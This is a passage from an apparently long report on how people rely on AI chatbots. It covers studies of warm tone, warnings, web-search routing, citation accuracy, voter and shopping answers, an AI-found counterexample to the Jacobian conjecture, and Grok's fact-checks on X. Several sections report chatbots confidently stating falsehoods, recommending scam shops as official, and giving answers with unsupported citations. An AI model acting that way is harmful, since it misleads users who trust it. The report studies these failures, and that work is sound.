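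People using the warm chatbot had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, a difference that would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. When Yazan and colleagues asked people how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its tone, and four of them treated the tone as a reason for distrust. Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked or on how many questions they got right.

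Warmth probably makes people agree more with answers in general, although Yazan and colleagues treat the effect as specific to wrong answers. In their estimates, the odds of agreeing with a right answer also nearly doubled, but that result just missed the usual threshold for significance. A general increase in agreement would raise overreliance and reduce underreliance, so warmth would be harmful in a bad system and mildly useful in a good one.

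The differences between people were much larger than the effect of tone. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions, 63 did so on none, and 54 did so on some. People who trusted chatbots checked less, and people checked more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. Whether the answer was wrong made no detectable difference to how often people checked. The chatbot's own links accounted for about 1 percent of the non-AI pages they visited.

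All this checking did little to improve accuracy. People who visited more ordinary websites were not noticeably more accurate, partly because Yazan and colleagues had written most of the questions around facts on which online sources disagree. For example, their answer key gives 2009 as the year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, but they concede that the chatbot's "wrong" answer of 2000 is defensible under a slightly different wording. People who tended to consult other AI tools did better, and Yazan and colleagues recommend the practice. But individuals did no better on questions where they consulted more AI tools than usual, so people who are good at this kind of task may simply be more likely to consult them.

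### Warnings and forced reflection

Bo and colleagues compared a warning with two other measures. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in two photographed jars, each with advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad. One group saw a reminder to verify the information after every piece of advice. Another saw words the model had produced with low probability highlighted in red. A third got the reasoning without the conclusion, such as the steps for estimating the beans without the final sum. A control group got the advice unchanged.

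The reminder was the only measure that significantly improved the appropriate reliance ratio, and it did so only on the logic questions, where people followed less bad advice and more good advice. This is the best result for a disclaimer in any of these experiments, but it is one success among six combinations of measure and task, so it needs replicating. The reminder may have worked on the logic questions because people can check a logical argument in their heads but have no practical way to check the number of beans in a photograph. No measure significantly changed how accurately people answered either kind of question.

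Highlighting led people to reject more bad advice on the logic questions, but they also seemed to follow good advice slightly less often, and they thought worse of the advice in general. One difficulty is that the probability measures how likely the word is, not whether the fact is true. A model may give a word low probability because there were several good ways to finish the sentence.

Withholding the conclusion is a mild way of forcing people to think. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, it helped participants resist bad advice on both tasks, but they took much longer. On the bean-jar task, it also made them ignore more good advice, by the loosest definition of reliance. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the same side effects, underreliance and extra mental effort, for forced reflection in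 general. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered each question alone before seeing any advice, which is itself forced reflection. Ordinary users who ask first and think afterwards may well overrely more than even the control group did.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, including the one by Bo and colleagues, and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures tested. A randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues is the most direct test of the warning that chatbots display. Medical students who saw the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice about as readily as those who saw no warning. In another of the studies, by Spearing and colleagues, a message about AI's unreliability made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false claims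 written by AI influenced them just as much.

Blanchard and colleagues therefore recommend measuring scepticism, checking and reliance separately, because one can change without the others. More specific warnings seem to work better. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues covering three kinds of task, people who read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail became better at catching its errors and relied on it more appropriately. A warning that a chatbot often confuses the tenancy rules of different countries would give the tenant something to look for.

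The review mainly concerns advice that carries an organisation's name, such as advice from an airline's service chatbot or a hospital's assistant. People might check such advice less because they assume the organisation has vetted it, and the organisation may advertise the tool as reliable while also displaying a disclaimer. Blanchard and colleagues found hardly any direct evidence on either point. Most of the experiments used general chatbots or invented systems like Theta, so nobody yet knows how much a familiar organisation's name adds to reliance.

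### Relying on a standing notice

A provider that depends on one fixed warning under the message box is using one of the weakest measures researchers have tested. Because the warning never changes, it can improve appropriate reliance only by prompting people to use knowledge or sources they already have. If it works by lowering trust in all answers, it does more harm as the system improves. In the example at the start of this section, the warning made people reject 18 right answers to avoid 2 wrong ones. With a system that is right 97 percent of the time, they would reject about 19 to avoid fewer than one. Where checking is quick, people who reject a right answer lose only the time it takes to confirm it, but many people have nothing to check against.

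The experiments support putting evidence next to the answer, where people can open it on the same page, and expressing doubt only about answers that are likely to be wrong. Both require more from the provider than adding a one-sentence warning. A warning could also depend on what the user is doing. Liu and colleagues recorded 77 people working with a model whose replies contained planted errors. Those who let the errors through tended to copy whole passages, return to the replies repeatedly, and accept a claim even after hesitating and asking a follow-up question. A notice that appeared when someone pasted three unedited paragraphs would at least reach the people who need it, although Liu and colleagues have shown only that this behaviour is associated with letting errors through.

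All of these experiments were short, and most participants were paid a few dollars to answer questions that didn't matter to them. People might check answers more when a deposit is at stake, or less when they are tired after work. Most of the systems were also wrong about half the time, far more often than a current chatbot is on ordinary questions, so participants who noticed had good reason to become suspicious.

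The models were also old. Yazan and colleagues had planned to reuse questions that AI systems had recently failed, but newer models could answer most of them, so the researchers had to write their own. As obvious errors become rarer, people will have fewer clues like the arithmetic about Brazil and may become less suspicious.

Repetition matters most for the standing notice, but it is what we learn least about from these experiments. Bo and colleagues' participants saw the reminder four times, while a regular user of ChatGPT will have seen its notice thousands of times. The researchers warn of *alarm fatigue*, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded. A provider could measure the notice's effect by hiding it from a random sample of users for a month and comparing how often they and other users open sources or ask for confirmation.

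## Using AI to find information

The links supplied in the experiments led to real and relevant pages, but a chatbot in ordinary use has to find such pages itself. It decides whether to search, turns the question into queries, selects pages from the results, writes an answer and attaches links. Any of these steps can go wrong even when the others go right, and the finished answer looks much the same whether or not there was an error.

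### From the question to the links

A chatbot that can search the web doesn't always do so. In January 2026, hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened. Wired attributed the error to the model's training data ending in September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, disputes that explanation. Two days after the raid, the center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between.

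The more likely cause is *routing*. Searching costs money and takes time, so an automated system decides from the wording and context of each question whether to search. The companies don't disclose how it decides. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, had also denied the capture, and its spokesman told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computation on it. CJR calls such failures a product defect, because the companies advertise live search as the way their answers stay current. That seems fair for a plain question about the news. But deciding when to search is hard to automate, because a model with only old information has to infer from it whether anything has changed.

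An answer without links suggests that the system did not search the web. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models voters' questions with web search switched on. Answers without citations were accurate and complete only a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time in Spanish.

When an AI system searches, the search engine receives the system's queries, not the user's question. If neither a tenant nor the system mentions where she lives, she can get a page about another country. De la Fuente and colleagues noticed literal translations in Spanish that confused voting locations with county election offices. If a confusion like that gets into the query, the system will search for the wrong thing.

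Choosing the right page takes more than preferring official ones. Arizona voters whose ballot signatures officials can't verify used to have five business days after Election Day to fix the problem, but a temporary law changed this to five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026. Five of the six models gave the old limit at least once. For the election of 3 November 2026, a voter who believed them would have thought the deadline was Tuesday 10 November, two days later than it was.

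GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models in the study, yet government sites supplied 95 percent of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38 percent of Gemini's. An official site can leave an old page or PDF online long after the rule has changed. Informal sources are also a weaker warning sign than one might expect. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common sources in a sample of Google's AI Overviews, but Facebook appeared in 5 percent of the correct answers and 7 percent of the wrong ones, a small difference.

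A model that has the right page can still state a conditional rule as if it had no conditions. When asked whether an Ohio voter who had missed the deadline to change their address could still vote, the models gave wrong or outdated answers 7 times out of 12. They often named the wrong polling place or overstated the consequences of voting there.

The links that AI search tools gave to their sources used to be very unreliable. For CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the Tow Center gave eight tools an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, in February 2025. The tools had to identify each article, its publisher and its date, and give its URL. Each excerpt was chosen because an ordinary Google search returned the article in its first three results. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37 percent for Perplexity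 to 94 percent for Grok 3. Of 200 citations from Grok 3, 154 led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles and signalled doubt only 15 times.

The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles correctly than the free versions, but they also gave more wrong answers because they declined to answer less often. Some publishers in the test blocked some of the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. This explains why a tool might not find an article, but not why it would invent a web address. Newer models have since replaced those that CJR tested, so its percentages are out of date. More recent studies deal mostly with a subtler problem, in which the link works but the page doesn't contain the information given in the answer.

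### A right answer with the wrong page

An AI answer can be correct even when the linked page doesn't support it. For example, a model may correctly state the legal limit on a tenant's deposit from its training data but link to a government page about repairs. An answer can also match its source and still be wrong because the page is out of date. Testing only correctness or only source support would miss one of these problems. Someone who wants to check an answer needs results from both tests, because source support determines whether opening the link will help.

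At the request of the *New York Times*, Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, measured how often Google's AI Overviews were correct and how often their cited sources supported them. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that the company entered questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions written by OpenAI, into Google Search. Oumi used one AI model to judge whether each Overview answered the question correctly and another to judge whether the cited passages supported each claim. When Gemini 3 generated the Overviews, 1,472 of 1,609 answers (91 percent) were correct, but 842 of those correct answers (57 percent) contained at least one unsupported claim. This left 39 percent of all answers both correct and fully supported.

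A similar figure, 56 percent, circulated more widely, along with 37 percent for Gemini 2. The Decoder presents both as shares of the correct answers, but according to Webb, they are shares of all answers, from just 158 queries for which Oumi had usable results from both models. As a share of the correct answers, the figure rose from about 42 to 60 percent. That rise is too large to be chance, although if Gemini 3 writes longer Overviews, part of it could come from the extra claims.

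Although Oumi counted 57 percent as unsupported, users may have been able to confirm the answer to their question more than 43 percent of the time. Oumi judged correctness on the question asked but support on everything in the Overview, which averaged three claims. An Overview that gave the right date with a good source, then added an unsupported aside, would count as unsupported. Saturn's test of financial advice used the same all-pass scoring. When Oumi counted claims individually, the sources supported 67 percent of them.

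Oumi also checked only the passages that Google's links pointed to, so the missing fact might appear elsewhere on the page. Unsupported claims may still be true, though Webb calls them hallucinations. However, Oumi excluded every Overview whose cited passages it couldn't locate, so users will encounter bad links that the study left out.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini's score on Google's corrected version is within about 3 percent of its SimpleQA score. That answers the objection about errors but not the one about ordinary searches, which are probably easier on average.

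Source support was also a larger problem than accuracy in a 2025 test of AI assistants' news answers by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. According to the report by EBU and BBC, the test involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45 percent of answers had at least one significant problem, 31 percent had serious problems with sourcing, and 20 percent had major problems with accuracy. A test that looked only for major inaccuracies would therefore have missed significant problems in at least 25 percent of all answers. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, which EBU (2025) attributes largely to poor sourcing. The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, and their underlying models have changed since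 the 2025 test.

### Voters and shoppers

The election study by de la Fuente and colleagues uses questions closer to what people need to know. For each of ten American states, they wrote 15 questions that a voter might ask and 5 leading questions about disputed claims. They asked six models every question in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. The models were those each company offered free in June 2026. Analysts checked the answers to the voter questions against answers they had compiled from official sources.

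In English, 71 percent of these answers were accurate and complete. GPT-5.5 scored 89 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84 percent, while the other four scored between 61 and 66 percent. In Spanish, the average fell to 55 percent. Some errors were basic. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. More seriously, several answers suggested that anyone may return another person's ballot, which is a crime in some circumstances in some states.

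These figures are probably worse than the national average, since the researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies. They asked each question only once per model and language, so small differences between models mean little. They tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which can lack safeguards that the companies build into their public chatbots. The gap between 89 and 61 percent is too wide for these limitations to explain, although Muse Spark, which ranked last, was the only model they had to test by hand.

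AI systems may direct shoppers to fraudulent websites. Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters and so has something to gain from alarm, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands and which regional websites those brands had. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. "Risky" sites included shops impersonating a brand, sellers of suspected fakes, and abandoned web addresses that a fraudster could take over later.

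*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Podqi collected 6,795 answers in September 2026 and counted every mention of a risky site, even in a warning. About 9 percent of answers mentioned one. Of those, 57 percent recommended the site, 34 percent listed it without comment and 9 percent warned against it, so roughly 5 percent of all answers recommended a risky site. The rate of mentions was highest for questions about regional sites, at 16 percent, and the chatbots sometimes named regional shops for brands that had none. The overall rate fell from 12 to 7 percent between two rounds in the same month, so these numbers may already be out of date. Podqi wrote the questions itself, and its results don't show how many real shoppers followed such a link or lost money.

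In one answer, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that the goods were genuine. A shopper who opened the link to check might well find the same false claim there, so the cited source would fully support the answer. She would need to start from something the fraudster doesn't control, such as the address printed on a product she already owns. Fraudsters manipulate ordinary search results too, and determining whether chatbots are worse than the search engines they are replacing would require asking both the same questions.

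### What the answer leaves out

The most common fault in the election answers was omission. In English, 16 percent of answers got the main point right but left out a deadline, an exception or a required step, while 6 percent were outdated and 6 percent were inaccurate. Omission also accounted for about two thirds of the drop in quality from English to Spanish. As with Saturn's financial answers, an answer can be true in every sentence and still leave out something that causes a voter who follows it to lose her vote.

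De la Fuente and colleagues count only the outdated and inaccurate answers, which together make up 12 percent, as liable to seriously mislead voters. Their coding rules suggest a higher figure, because they classed an answer as incomplete if someone who followed it could have their ballot rejected, miss a deadline or get turned away at the polls. Those consequences are as bad as those of most of the outright errors.

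Utah is the clearest example. Mail ballots there have a field for four digits of an identification number, but officials will count a ballot without the digits if they can verify the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature. They also asked three broader questions about voting by mail, which produced 36 answers. Only 9 of these mentioned the digits, and only 4 of the 9 explained that a signature would do. The models usually mentioned the exception when a user already suspected it and asked.

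A user who checks only the sentences in a chatbot's answer has almost no chance of noticing an omission. She is more likely to notice one if she reads the rest of the linked page, and perhaps if she asks the chatbot what exceptions there are and looks each one up. Neither takes long, but both require her to doubt an answer in which she has found nothing wrong.

A provider can avoid leaving steps out of instructions by giving links instead of a summary. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that in February 2026 Google began replacing some of its written summaries with lists of links, apparently more often for election questions than for others. Voters who get only links have to read the sources themselves to find the instructions.

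### Candidates that are cheap to check

So far the user has had to depend on the system at least a little, either to choose an honest page or not to leave something out. Sometimes she doesn't depend on it at all, because she can check the answer herself. If someone tells her that her keys are under the sofa, she can look, and it doesn't matter whether that person is usually right.

A source with no authority can still be worth consulting if the user can check its suggestions. Suppose a check takes two minutes and never makes a mistake, and each of an AI system's suggestions has a one in ten chance of being right, independently of the others. The user will need ten suggestions on average to get a right one, and will spend 20 minutes checking. With a system that is right nine times in ten, checking would take about 2.2 minutes on average. The user ends up with a correct answer in both cases,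 so the system's reliability affects only how long the search takes.

The best recent example comes from mathematics. A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its *Jacobian determinant* describes how the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the Jacobian conjecture, which had stood for decades, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the first. A single map that has such a determinant but sends two different points to the same point is enough to refute the conjecture, because no map can send that point back to both.

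In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic and Harvard University, announced a map of this kind. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge had used the model Claude Fable 5 to work on the problem. Baez (2026) gives the whole check in one short post. The map sends (x, y, z) to three numbers:

F₁ = y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³

F₂ = 3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y

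F₃ = 2x − x³z − 3x²y

It sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, xy is −3/2, so xy + 1 and 3xy + 4 are both −1/2, and

F₁ = 9/4 × 1/4 + 13/2 × (−1/8) = 9/16 − 13/16 = −1/4.

The other coordinates take a minute each to check. Showing that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes more algebra, but a computer can do it almost instantly. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, on the blog *What's new*, that the example is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up by brute force. Because the example can be checked directly, people could confirm it without knowing how often Claude is right about algebra.

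Few results can be checked with so little arithmetic. A long proof may have thousands of steps, any of which could be wrong, and an expert can take weeks to read it. If someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean or Isabelle, a program can check it. The reader then needs to trust the program and confirm that the formal statement has the intended meaning. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the counterexample in Isabelle on the day of the announcement, and others verified it in Lean.

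Without such a program, checking AI's output can become the bottleneck. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website on the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, says that people with little mathematical training post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI system has written and checked, and that nobody reads them. Some of the proofs may be right, but each would take a long time to check and comes from a source with no track record.

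### Finding a solution and finding a paper

In October 2025, a successful literature search for a problem on Bloom's website was also later described as a discovery. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had been using ChatGPT to search the literature and tried it on an Erdős problem that the site listed as open. Sawhney told Scientific American that "it just told me there was a reference." Sawhney contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician then working for OpenAI, and together they used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

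eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes the posts that followed. Sellke wrote that the ten problems were "listed as open", which was true. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers that already solved them. On the site, "open" meant only that Bloom personally didn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake. Sawhney and Sellke's own account appears in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) under the heading "Deep literature search".

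The search succeeded. It found papers that Bloom had missed, though he knows these problems better than almost anyone, and a mathematician could confirm each find by reading it. Weil also claimed that nobody had solved the problems before, but each solution the search found was an earlier paper.

Checking whether a result is new is much harder than checking whether it is true, because an earlier version could be anywhere in the published literature. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two enthusiasts, believed they had the first Erdős problem solved entirely by an AI model, and Barreto posted it on Christmas morning in 2025. Within hours, Quanta Magazine reports, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Ten days later, Barreto and Price had a solution to a different problem, and a program certified its logic. This time nobody could find an earlier proof, which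 is about the best evidence of novelty anyone can have.

AI systems have since made real discoveries on Bloom's list, including OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. But a team led by Google DeepMind reported in January that it had run Gemini on 700 problems marked open, solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine more. For the rest, there may be no published solution, or Gemini may have missed it.

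The tenant faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If a chatbot cites an exception to the deposit limit and links to the rule, she can read the rule herself. But if it answers that there are no exceptions, no single page is likely to confirm that, so she has to rely on it having searched thoroughly.

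## Using AI to judge whether a claim is true

A user who asks a chatbot only whether a claim is true has its verdict as her only check. Most such exchanges are private, but on the social network X, anyone can tag the chatbot Grok in a reply to a post and ask "is this true?" Grok posts its answer in the thread, where other readers see it and researchers can collect it.

### "@grok is this true?"

X added Grok to its threads in March 2025. Over the next six months, people asked it whether something was true more often than they sent it any other message, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for a fact-check between February and September 2025, including those sent to a similar account run by Perplexity. The latest version of the paper, which appeared in September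 2026 as *Fact-checking using AI*, puts the number at 1,555,275, as Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?*.

In the earlier version, fact-checking made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) used an AI model to sort 169,137 exchanges with Grok from spring 2025 and found a higher share, 17.8 percent. In that sample, 76.8 percent of users had called on Grok only once. This probably understates repeat use, because a random sample catches only some of each person's posts.

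People who asked Grok for fact-checks were more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Supporters of both parties questioned posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, which Renault and colleagues describe in the earlier version, reading an AI fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Some people therefore judge Grok's fact-checks partly by their opinion of Grok, which is sensible only if that opinion reflects how accurate Grok is.

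### How good the verdicts are

In the latest version of Wack and Warren's paper, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. The verdicts of Grok-3, an older model, matched a fact-checker's rating 57.9 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3 percent of the time. The gap was wider in the earlier version, where the figures for 100 posts were 54.5 and 64.0 percent. Both samples are small, but the newer one gives little reason to think that Grok did worse than a fourth fact-checker would have.

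Agreement of 58 percent doesn't mean that Grok was wrong on the other 42 percent, because sometimes the fact-checker was wrong. For a rough estimate, suppose that each post has one correct rating, that a fact-checker chooses it with probability a, and that mistakes are independent and fall evenly on the other two ratings. Two fact-checkers then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²/2,

which equals 0.593 when a is about 0.75. The same reasoning gives Grok an accuracy of about 0.73. If Grok and the fact-checkers tend to fall for the same things, both figures are too high. Even without that, roughly one rating in four would be wrong, whoever gave it, though some of those mistakes would only be between "true" and "uncertain".

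Wack and Warren studied Grok's verdicts on a larger scale. They collected 47,899 requests, a tenth of those from January and February 2026 that contained phrases like "is this true". After they excluded replies and deleted posts, 29,294 questioned posts remained. Grok judged 19,042 of these either true or false, and 51.4 percent of those verdicts were "true". Of all the posts it answered about, it gave a mixed verdict on 20 percent and declined to give one on only 2 percent.

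Wack and Warren conclude that people on X doubt true posts about as often as false ones. This follows only if Grok's verdicts are accurate, since random verdicts would also have labeled about half the posts true. To check the verdicts, they gave a sample of 600 requests to a Perplexity model that searches the web. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of its "false" ones, or 82 percent overall.

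Two models can agree on 82 percent of claims at very different levels of accuracy. If they are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, each must be right about 90 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), and when they agree they are wrong only about 1 percent of the time. But two models that are each right only 80 percent of the time will also agree on 82 percent of claims if both are wrong on 11 percent. In that case, about 13 percent of the verdicts they agree on are wrong. Wack and Warren accept that shared errors would make their check look better than it is.

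Different models can make the same error. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several of them about an AI-generated picture that supposedly showed the window through which a passenger was nearly sucked out of a Ryanair plane. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all treated it as real. A user who doubted Grok and asked the other two would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

Grok gives readers little help in checking its verdicts. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4 percent of its answers named or linked a source, 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. For most readers, the only task is to verify the answer, which they may not have asked for.

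X has a slower system, Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes on posts and rate one another's notes, and X displays the ones that score well. Only 3.3 percent of the questioned posts carried a displayed note. The typical note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, whereas Grok typically answered in 59 seconds. X never displays a note saying that a post is accurate, so people who doubt a true post can't use the notes to confirm it. X displayed notes on 152 posts that Grok had judged true. In 57 percent of these cases, the note said the post's main claim was false, so either the note or Grok was wrong.

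### Claims that someone has already checked

The Ryanair picture was part of a trial that Full Fact began in February 2026. Its reporters put a neutrally worded question about each claim to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing a fact-check, and again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before their articles came out and 6 afterwards. Of the 33, 27 involved pictures or video. For example, Grok and ChatGPT both misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as a fire in Tel Aviv. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the error rate is unknown.

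Some answers improved once the articles were online. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to debunk an AI-generated image of Earth that was supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, but two other Gemini models still gave the wrong answer. Grok stopped attributing an invented remark to Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor of New York.

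OpenAI objected that Full Fact had tested the models through a developer interface and had given them links to posts instead of the image or video files. That could explain some of the errors, since a model that can't open a post has to judge a picture it hasn't seen, but it would still be wrong to answer confidently. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the articles on these claims were already online. The retest is therefore weak evidence of how a newer Gemini would have done a day before publication, which is what the trial was meant to test.

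Finding an existing fact-check also made the largest difference in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Stanford University. The study tested whether 15 models could reproduce the ratings that the American organisation PolitiFact had given to more than 6,000 claims, on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The score, called macro F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a model misses claims that deserve a rating and when it gives that rating to the wrong ones. Standard models working from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, partly because a near miss, such as "Mostly True" where PolitiFact had said "Half True", earned no credit.

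Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models that reasoned before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's models, which hardly ever cited a page. When the researchers gave the models summaries of the most relevant PolitiFact articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

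DeVerna and colleagues infer that models are limited by access to the right information rather than by how they reason about it. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could score well by copying. Search allowed much the same thing, since GPT-4o with search linked to the PolitiFact article on the claim in 46 percent of its answers. The experiment does show that models can find and repeat a published verdict, which is useful to anyone asking about an old claim. It is a much weaker test of whether they can reach a verdict from raw evidence. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may reason better.

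More recent tests suggest that models are still worse at judging evidence than at recalling facts. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London (UCL) published *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which tested up to 33 leading models. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that the best models answered 88 to 96 percent of textbook questions correctly, but scored only 71 to 77 percent when asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim. Accuracy also fell from 88.6 percent in English to 83.6 percent in Hindi and Bengali and 78.3 percent in Swahili. Heath's *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (2026) links this drop to the small amount of online text in some languages.

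Chatbots usually debunk false claims that others have already exposed. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025 and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access, which debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise of a leading question that asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

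NPR judged answers fairly strictly, counting muddled ones as failures. For example, it failed a Meta AI answer that attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the magazine *Le Point* and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. NPR was much more lenient with ordinary search engines, failing a page of results only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines. AI summaries on search pages failed more often than either, and Microsoft Bing's failed most of the time.

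NPR's result differs from Full Fact's mostly because of timing. NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of every story, some of them months old, whereas Full Fact asked its questions before it had written its own articles. The mix of claims also matters, because most of the errors in Full Fact's trial involved images, and a picture with a false caption may have no text to search for. A working paper by Wack, cited by NPR, found directly that AI tools depend on the available sources, giving inaccurate information more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Grok missed some manipulated material and at other times answered correctly, citing human fact-checkers such as Factnameh.

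Settled questions of public policy are easier for AI models, but the models still make mistakes. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a separate benchmark, Full Fact's staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main misinformation on the more sensitive civic topics. But some gave outdated rules as current, and several presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as applying throughout the country. A tenant in Scotland who asks whether a post about English law is true could easily be told with confidence that it is, even though that law doesn't apply to them.

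If chatbots depend on other people's checking, they could also reduce how much of it gets done. Indicator describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, the numbers of contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Something else may have changed on X at the same time. Renault and colleagues also noticed a drop in new notes, but they don't claim that Grok caused it. Still, volunteers have less reason to write a note when a bot has already answered within a minute, and if they leave, the bot will have less checking to draw on.

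### What a verdict of "true" is worth

How far a user can trust an AI checker's verdict depends on both the checker's accuracy and the share of the claims she gives it that are true. Suppose a checker is right 85 percent of the time, on true claims and on false ones. If half the claims are true, 85 percent of its "true" verdicts are correct. But if she checks 2,000 rumours of which only 5 percent are true, it labels as true 85 of the 100 true rumours and 285 of the 1,900 false ones. Only 85 of those 370 "true" verdicts, or 23 percent, are correct.

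The checker hasn't become any worse. There are just so many false claims that its mistakes on them outnumber the true claims it recognises. In general, if a share s of the claims is true and the checker is right with probability r on both kinds, the chance that a "true" verdict is correct is

rs / (rs + (1 − r)(1 − s)).

Wack and Warren compare the share of "true" verdicts in three systems. The table uses those shares as if every verdict were correct, and shows how the same checker, at 85 percent accuracy, would perform on each collection of claims.

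| Claims to check | Share true | "True" verdicts that are correct | "False" verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that people asked Grok about | 51.4% | 86% | 84% |
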